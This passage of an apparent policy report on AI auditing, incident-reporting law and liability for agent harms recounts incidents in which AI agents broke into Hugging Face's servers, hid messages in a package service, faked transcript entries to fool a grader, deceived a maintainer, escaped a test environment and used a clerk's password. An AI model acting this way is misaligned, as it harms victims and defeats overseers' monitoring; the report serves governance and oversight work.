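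Social ties are harder to regulate than financial ones. Few people know how to test frontier models, and those who do may have former colleagues at the developers or hope to work there. A register can list shareholdings and past jobs but can't easily list friendships. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts, which are also harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An evaluator who thinks developers should stop building such models may be too ready to find danger, while one who admires the technology may excuse it too easily.

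Barring auditors with recent ties to a developer would remove some conflicts of interest, but because experts are in short supply, it could also exclude many of the people able to recognise a problem. Gomez and colleagues note that audits of a model's behaviour require scarce AI safety specialists, while much of the work on logging and access controls needs only ordinary IT audit skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

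As a compromise, specialists with disclosed ties could run the tests, while an auditor with no ties could choose the scope, check the evidence and sign the opinion. The auditor would still have to know enough to notice a badly designed test, so this would reduce the shortage of independent experts but not end it.

### Who would check the auditors?

The most familiar remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body checks that an audit firm is competent and impartial before the firm can issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 already provides a basis for this. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that it covers impartiality but has no requirements on shared models or tamper-evident evidence. An accredited firm could therefore audit the purchasing agent with the same model the agent runs on. Firms that are already accredited tend to favour accreditation most, which is a reason to have someone else write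 the requirements.

Accreditation mostly tests whether a firm can do good work, so an oversight board could check the work itself. The board would reopen a sample of finished audits, examine the evidence behind each opinion and penalise firms that signed without enough of it. The United States has had such a board for auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A board for AI audits would create the consequences that bad opinions now lack, though it would need some of the same scarce experts.

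Auditors can fail to keep up with their tools even when an established regulator oversees them. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the country's six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. If financial auditors haven't measured this after a century of practice, readers have reason to be wary of an AI auditor whose makers give no error rate.

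Changing who pays the evaluator would address the oldest conflict of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that companies fund their evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. For example, developers could pay into a common pool, and an independent body could assign an evaluator to each. Evaluators would then lose no business by writing a harsh report, provided the developers had no say over the body. The paper also recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding records. This rule would be easy to adopt, and the six companies in the accord could write it into their auditors' contracts this month.

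In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, replacing a client-paid auditor with one appointed by a third party adds less than nine percentage points to the share of missed faults of the harder types that an audit surfaces, if the tools and evidence are already good. The gain is this small because they assume that client-paid auditors report 90% of what they find. If these auditors reported only half, a good audit would surface 43% of those faults instead of 77%, and switching to a third-party appointee would double the 43%. Anyone who thinks client payment is a minor problem is relying on a similar assumption.

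Regular rotation would keep an auditor from growing too close to a client, but Charnock and colleagues point out that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. In a six-week assignment like the one Transluce has at OpenAI, much of the time could be spent learning where the records are. Developers could instead rotate individual staff on different dates, so that someone who knows the systems always remains.

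Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. Charnock and colleagues suggest shielding auditors from legal liability when they test within an agreed scope and report through agreed channels. Researchers without such an agreement would need a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from some legal penalties if they meet set conditions.

### The case against fixing standards early

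A standard that a regulator adopts now could soon require the wrong tests. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as immature. Companies might keep paying for a required test, and treating a pass as proof of safety, after agents have learned to recognise it. Adopting a standard early can also entrench whoever is selling certificates at the time. Desai, who wants clearer standards, warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

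Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest that an audit of a high-risk agent should score at least 2 on all three questions, but in their model this rule can reject the more effective audit. An audit that barely meets the threshold finds 46% of the missed faults of the harder types, while the internal team with different tools and better records finds 52% but fails because it scores 1 for who controls it. They treat the thresholds as placeholders until someone plants known faults in real systems and measures how many each kind of audit finds.

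These objections are much stronger against fixed tests than against rules for auditors. A fixed set of forged invoices could be useless within months, because a developer can train an agent to pass it. But a rule that bars auditors from auditing controls they helped design will make as much sense after the next model comes out as it does now, and so will a rule that they disclose who paid, which model did the checking and what the client refused to show.

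## How do agent incidents come to light, and which must be reported?

Annual audits come too late to catch an agent that is breaking into a server today, so regulators also need to hear about incidents soon after they happen. Reporting laws rarely produced that information in 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that agents had broken into, and developers that chose to disclose. Some disclosures were not entirely voluntary. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

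### What the law requires

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that escape containment, but California, New York and Illinois have reporting laws for developers of the largest models. The EU has separate reporting duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and for providers of high-risk systems.

| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
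|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
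| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt; yearly summary by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential as a rule | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
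| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | National market surveillance authorities | Confidential as a rule | Set by each member state |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the state can fine only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for failing to report. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* limit fines in the same way. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority.

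The 72-hour deadlines also start earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section that takes effect in January, the 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion that one has occurred.

None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. If the breach had qualified as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by August 27, and to New York by August 15 if that state's law had been in force. OpenAI could have met both deadlines and still not told Services Australia until September 10.

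*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a draft federal bill from July, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on incident reporting. It adds that the sponsor's summary of the bill names all three state laws.

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has published a template for these reports, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

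DLA Piper (2025) says the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems falls mainly on providers. According to the law firm Freshfields, the two-day deadline applies to a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Pustozerova and colleagues say the duty began to apply on August 2, 2026, and the Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template well before then (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Because most other high-risk rules have been postponed, the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

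None of the five duties would require the manufacturer to report the invoice fraud, because the company didn't train a model and paying bills is not a high-risk use. It would presumably call its bank and the police, neither of which collects information on how AI agents fail.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as any of four things:

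1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

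A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

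The agents' cyberattack on Hugging Face was unsupervised, but it injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that category.

They wrote in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's August findings on faked transcript entries strengthen the argument that the agents used deception. But the agents faked the entries to fool an automated grader, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

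The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI was running a test designed to elicit hacking, but the design didn't include forged records or an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But a similar group of agents could do far more damage to a hospital network, so a developer could reasonably read the condition either way. It would have to decide within days, often before it understood what had happened. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a company to already have the information that reports are supposed to produce.

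California has chosen the narrow reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings more than two weeks later, but the office did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local (2026) in September that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

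New York and Illinois would probably have reached the same result if their laws had been in force, but another regulator could read the same wording more broadly. New York's act has a section on rulemaking, so its office may be able to clarify the definition before the next incident.

The definition doesn't fit the other 2026 incidents any better. During the UK test, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer by inventing people to apply pressure, but the states count only deception against the model's developer. The Medicare agent broke into a government portal, apparently without deceiving OpenAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the states' standard.

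California's lawmakers deliberately made the law this narrow. A State Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

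### OpenAI's reports to the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, though it isn't clear that the company had to. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach arguably led to none of these. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

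The duty also begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a second gap. The law still covers the breach, but only because a few of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A company's duty to report a break-in shouldn't depend on whether a few of the agents ran on a released model.

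The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. No outcome had been announced when Fischer and Presta wrote about it on November 30. OpenAI has since filed a report about the German wiki as well. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the agents there ran on an unreleased model that would fall outside the duty to report.

The EU has done better than California so far, because the AI Office received a report and could ask for more. But that depended on OpenAI's willingness to file, and another developer could decide that the law doesn't require a report.

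### Who else can report an incident?

Victims can sometimes report an incident themselves. The three states must set up a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, although officials have to review only developers' reports and "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face could have filed a report in July, but the form requires filers to explain why an incident qualifies. It knew that an automated intruder had taken over its servers but couldn't have known whether the intruder had deceived its own developer. Other victims don't notice the incident at all. Services Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email.

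Employees often know more about an incident than its victims do. California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

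An engineer on an unrelated team who found the agents' message board would not be a covered employee under California's new whistleblower provisions, though the state's general whistleblower law might help. Lawmakers removed contractors from the new protections while amending the bill. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has no whistleblower section. A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (2025) describes a similar EU channel that opened in November 2025. The new California and Illinois provisions don't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, although the wiki incident became public because of press reports.

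Public databases collect incidents from volunteers and news reports. In 2024, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* said they depended on citizens' reports, unpaid data entry and irregular donations. They are especially poorly suited to agent incidents, because someone has to notice an incident before a volunteer can record it, and the evidence is usually in a company's private logs.

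### Agents built on open models

Agents that run on open models need independent reporting the most, because the model's developer can't see what they do. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue this in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October memo responding to New York's law. They cite a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, no developer would have transcripts to search.

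Open models can also misbehave without anyone planning it. The open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not intrude on anyone else's system, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The public knows about this near miss because cybersecurity researchers reported it.

Matias and Zhang object to laws that depend on how much computing went into training a model. A small model with a browser and a company's bank login can do more harm than a much larger one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, and collect incident reports from the whole supply chain. If the purchasing agent ran on an open model, the manufacturer could report what was in the agent's logs, the software vendor could report similar failures at other customers, and the bank could report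 where the payment went, none of which the model's developer would ever learn.

Matias and Zhang warn that early reports from different organisations would be hard to compare, because there are no standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They also think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose cheap reporting tools and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Neither proposal would get a criminal running an agent at home to report an incident, so only the victims could report it.

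### Learning or punishment?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares established reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. It identifies seven design choices: the system's goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident count, how close an incident must come to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next.

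A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. The system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies accountable for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both. A company may volunteer an embarrassing mistake to an agency that only studies mistakes but withhold it from one that might fine it. California's law combines the two goals, with a yearly summary for learning and mandatory reports and fines for accountability. The state mostly collects reports of incidents that have already hurt someone, which are more useful for punishment than for prevention.

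Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, since each sees a different part of an incident. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. According to one study they cite, the agency's reporting systems capture about 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife. Most of those reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied another 7% and added details to a further 7%.

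A similar arrangement for AI agents could have one channel for developers and others for deployers, testing firms and banks. The existing public databases could contribute to it but couldn't replace it. Wei and Heim say that independent databases lack support from the companies and often lack the details needed to prevent another incident. Eight of the nine industries had other systems besides such databases.

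### What should a report contain?

The state forms have only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could describe the whole Hugging Face breach in one paragraph and still comply.

Pustozerova and colleagues want far more. Their study concerns attacks on agents, but they suggest that the same description of an agent could serve for incidents that agents cause. They repeatedly distinguish what the design allowed from what the agent actually did. A report on the invoice fraud might read like this:

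| | By design | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A manager approves payments above $5,000 | No person approved any step before the payment |
| Tools | Mailbox, supplier websites, supplier records, payments | The agent used all four within a minute |
| Identity | The agent has its own login | It used a clerk's password on the supplier's website |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers' habits | It relied on a false note from March |
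| Trust | No rule for bank details received by email | It accepted the emailed account number |

Differences between the columns help an investigator find the cause. In this case the agent stayed within its payment limit, and the fault was partly in the design, which had no rule for emailed bank details. A complete report would also include who started any chain of delegated work, how the agents communicated and which protocol versions they used.

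The company's conduct matters as much as these details about the agent. Arnold and Llerena would ask how long detection took, whether staff had seen similar incidents before, which safeguards were off, and what the company would change before restarting. For the Hugging Face breach, the answer about earlier incidents would have included the forbidden internet access in May and the on-call staff's advice in June to let a run continue.

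How much detail an incident report needs depends on its purpose, and Pustozerova and colleagues say nobody has settled what that purpose is. Engineers need nearly everything the agent read if they are trying to reproduce a failure, while a court needs unaltered evidence. People may also give honest but conflicting accounts of what happened. For example, a clerk may have thought the agent was checking bank details, while a vendor thought the clerk was checking them.

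### How reports can cause harm

Detailed reports can expose secrets. An attacker could break into a company's agent solely to force the company to file a report, then read the confidential information in it. Publishing only totals reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a regulator publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A competitor could file four fake reports in that category. If the category is then published, the competitor learns that someone else has reported such an incident.

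Agents can also corrupt reports. A compromised agent might alter the logs a report is based on, and an attacker who knows what the form covers can plan an attack that leaves those fields looking normal. If the company uses an agent to write its reports, hidden instructions could make that agent omit a fact or include a password. A report that looks ordinary can still contain hidden data, and longer reports have more places to hide it.

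Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with standard categories, and giving courts and technical investigators more detail than the public. This would protect confidentiality if each category were broad enough to contain several companies. But a form with only categories would have worked badly for the July incident, because no one would have thought to include a category for agents using a package service as a message board. Adding a free-text section that only investigators can read seems worth the risk to confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena add that officials must be able to share the information they receive, and criticise state laws that restrict sharing of assessments of companies' internal AI use. Outside experts greatly improved the public's understanding of the Hugging Face breach, which they could do only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published information.

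### Who should investigate?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack explained how the agents behaved and why. But according to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired them. Their access covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

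Most of what the public knows about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". METR had limited time, and a narrow question may have made its answer more reliable. But another developer would learn more from its report about how agents organise an attack than about why OpenAI let a test continue despite having a working alarm.

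In US aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can subpoena records. It is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator too. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but the board writes its own analysis, which may cover training, maintenance and management as well as the aircraft. The board looks for a probable cause, not legal fault, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

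| | METR at OpenAI | An aviation accident board |
|---|---|---|
| Why the investigators get in | The company invites them | The law gives them the power |
| Who sets the scope | The company and the investigators agree on it | The board |
| Can they examine management? | Not under this agreement | Yes |
| Records | Whatever the company kept | Flight recorders that airliners must carry |

Copying the board exactly would be a mistake, because a full accident investigation often takes a year or more, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. But the board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, which would be soon enough for other developers to check their own systems. An AI board would also need an incident report before it could start investigating, because an agent's break-in can leave no visible damage.

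Repairs after an incident can destroy evidence that investigators need. When OpenAI shut down its package service in July, the cleanup erased the agents' old message board. The EU has a useful rule for high-risk systems. Providers must investigate serious incidents, but Freshfields explains that they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A similar rule for developers' internal systems should let them stop an attack immediately, as long as they first copy whatever evidence they can.

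### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents
5. specify what data developers must preserve
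6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Most of the known 2026 incidents happened during training, evaluation or internal use, which is a strong reason for reporting rules to cover those settings. GovAI's proposal would also close a gap in the EU's rules, which don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the forum plays no part in mandatory reporting (Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*). If OpenAI had told other developers in June that its agents were leaving messages in a package service, those developers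 could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

### Would near misses overwhelm regulators?

OpenAI discovered on July 4 that its agents had taken over the package service. If near misses had to be reported, a report would have been due on July 7 under a 72-hour rule. That was the day OpenAI resumed testing and three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day rule, the report would have been due on July 19, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. Even the earlier report might have changed nothing, because the state laws don't give the offices that receive reports the power to stop a test.

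Too many reports could also make a reporting duty useless. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes this autumn. If they reported 20,000 of them, ten officials spending an hour on each report would need a year to get through them. The companies that monitor their agents most carefully would also file the most reports and look the most dangerous.

Arnold and Llerena's proposals would reduce both problems. Developers would quickly send a brief notice of each severe incident and cover the rest in periodic reports, where they could combine and anonymise minor cases. The rapid notice needs a trigger that staff can recognise at once, such as an agent gaining administrator access without permission. That trigger would have covered the takeover of the package service but not every agent that tried a forbidden web address. In the periodic reports, developers should state how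 many runs they examined, so that readers don't mistake a high count from careful searching for bad behaviour.

### Would a safe harbour excuse the company?

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, since they may otherwise stay silent to avoid lawsuits. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

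A safe harbour could allow a company to let a dangerous test continue, report the result promptly and escape the consequences. How serious this risk is depends on which penalties the safe harbour removes. California's maximum fine is $1 million, as much as OpenAI was spending on its own investigation every two days, so waiving it would give a company little reason to be candid. Protection from victims' lawsuits would be a much stronger incentive, but it would leave victims such as Hugging Face to bear their own losses.

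Aviation offers a narrower model. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which people who report mistakes are not punished and officials remove identifying details. For AI developers, this would mean protecting the on-call employee who admits to misjudging an alert and whose account investigators may need most.

A pilot could also give the company some protection. Nobody could use a prompt and complete report as evidence against the developer that filed it, but the developer would lose this protection if it had hidden the incident or failed to make the repairs it promised. Victims would keep their right to sue. Hugging Face, for example, could still bring a claim over the break-in using records from its own servers.

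## Who is legally responsible today when an agent causes harm?

Hugging Face can't sue the agents that broke into its servers, because an AI agent is not a legal person. It can't own money, make a contract in its own name or appear as a defendant. A victim has to show that a person or company is responsible, usually the developer, the vendor, the deployer or the user.

Air Canada tried to avoid this rule. In 2022 its website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision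 is final but doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave advice, but it would be odd to hold a company less responsible for software that it also allows to act.

### The main routes

| Route | What the claimant must prove | How an agent complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a foreseeable harm | Nobody chose the harmful step, and several companies contributed to it |
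| Product liability | A defect in a product caused injury or property damage | Software may not count as a product, and purely financial losses usually don't qualify |
| Responsibility for others | Someone working for the defendant committed a wrong in that role | Software isn't a person who can commit a wrong |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise to the claimant | Strangers have no contract, and many contracts cap damages |
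| Consumer protection | The defendant used an unfair or deceptive business practice | The remedy may be a court order that pays the victim nothing |
| Computer-crime law | The defendant entered a system without permission, with the knowledge or intent that the statute requires | Perhaps no person knew or intended anything of the kind |

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified at September's Senate hearing, told Liu that negligence, product liability and laws against unfair or deceptive practices may all apply to the Hugging Face attack. But he expects "a lot of confusing case law".

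### Negligence, foreseeability and several companies

Negligence is the most flexible route because it applies to almost any careless conduct. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable company could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact steps that led to it. OpenAI would gain little by showing that nobody predicted a message board in a package service. After the warnings of May and June, a break-in elsewhere was arguably foreseeable by July. A manufacturer using a purchasing agent has a better argument that it could not have foreseen the harm, especially if the vendor never warned it. That argument weakens with each incident developers disclose.

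Causation is harder to prove when several companies are involved. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the developer's model missed a forgery, the vendor left out a check, the manufacturer let the agent change bank details without approval, and a criminal lied. A loss can have more than one legal cause, so none of them avoids liability merely by blaming the others. But the unpaid supplier must show that each defendant's own carelessness made a difference. For the developer, that means showing that a more carefully trained model would have caught this particular forgery. Rerunning the agent may not settle this, because results vary from run to run.

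In many places, a careless company owes a stranger nothing for a purely financial loss, meaning one that involves no injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to local businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of part of Los Angeles. Courts make exceptions, for example where the two sides have a special relationship or the defendant carelessly gave false information. Moffatt won under the false-information exception. But misdirected payments, late orders and investigators' bills are the most likely results of an office agent's mistakes, and the general rule would bar claims for many of them.

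### Product liability

In a strict product-liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. American plaintiffs already bring such claims over chatbots. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so the case could continue if the court rejected one theory. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes product-liability claims by the family of Zane Shamblin, who allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide. These are allegations, and neither case concerns a break-in by an agent.

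Lawyers have argued for decades about whether software is a product or a service under US law. Even if a court treats an agent as a product, strict liability normally covers only injury and damage to property other than the product itself. It would therefore fit much better when a warehouse agent drives a forklift into someone than when an agent pays the wrong account.

### Acting on someone's behalf

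In law, an "agent" is traditionally a person or company that acts for someone else. Employers must generally pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. This rule requires a person who committed the wrong, and the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If the manufacturer's clerk carelessly wipes a supplier's records, the manufacturer is responsible for the clerk's carelessness. If the manufacturer's AI purchasing agent wipes them, the supplier has to show that a person or company was at fault, or find another legal basis for its claim.

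*Mobley v. Workday* applies the traditional sense of "agent" to a software company. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

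Both orders are preliminary, and neither found that the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a vendor that takes over a decision from its customer could share responsibility for it. But the theory depends on the wording of employment-discrimination law, so it wouldn't automatically cover a vendor whose agent pays invoices.

### Contract

Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the result. The manufacturer therefore can't escape an order for 5,000 brackets just because no clerk saw it. Federal law also requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the party it binds, but doesn't settle whether an order is attributable to that party if the agent had no authority to place it.

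A contract claim can avoid several of the problems with negligence. The supplier needs to prove that the manufacturer broke a promise, regardless of the agent's or the clerk's state of mind, and it can recover financial losses. But the contract determines how much it can recover, and a software vendor may limit its liability to a year's fees, which could be far less than the losses an agent can cause in an afternoon.

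### Whose intent counts under computer-crime law?

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Violators face criminal penalties and, in some cases, lawsuits by victims. A person who deliberately sends an agent to break into a water utility's computers clearly has the required intent. But if an agent breaks into a computer to finish a task that didn't require a break-in, the person who assigned the task may not have known that the computer existed. Fischer and Presta conclude that when AI systems act by themselves, nobody can identify a clear responsible party under the CFAA. The law firm Shumaker is more cautious, saying that courts have to decide whose conduct and intent to attribute to the agent's actions.

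*Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first case in which a federal appeals court considered an AI agent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to stop using agents on Amazon's systems (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The judge reasoned that Amazon's refusal mattered even if the account holders had given permission (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

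The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains its reasoning:

1. The act punishes "whoever" gains access, and "whoever" means a person or company.
2. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that gains access.
3. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.
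4. The user therefore accesses Amazon, and Perplexity does not.

The court distinguished an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, in which a company had itself caused messages to be sent on Facebook. It also applied the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws narrowly, because Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. The claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reasons.

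In this ruling, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on one issue. It did not decide the whole case for Perplexity, or hold that companies aren't responsible for their agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims". Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's own systems, with no customer involved. If such an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user, though a claimant would still have to prove intent.

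The ruling may also shift risk to users. In a comment published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers, because the court identified them as the ones with access. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

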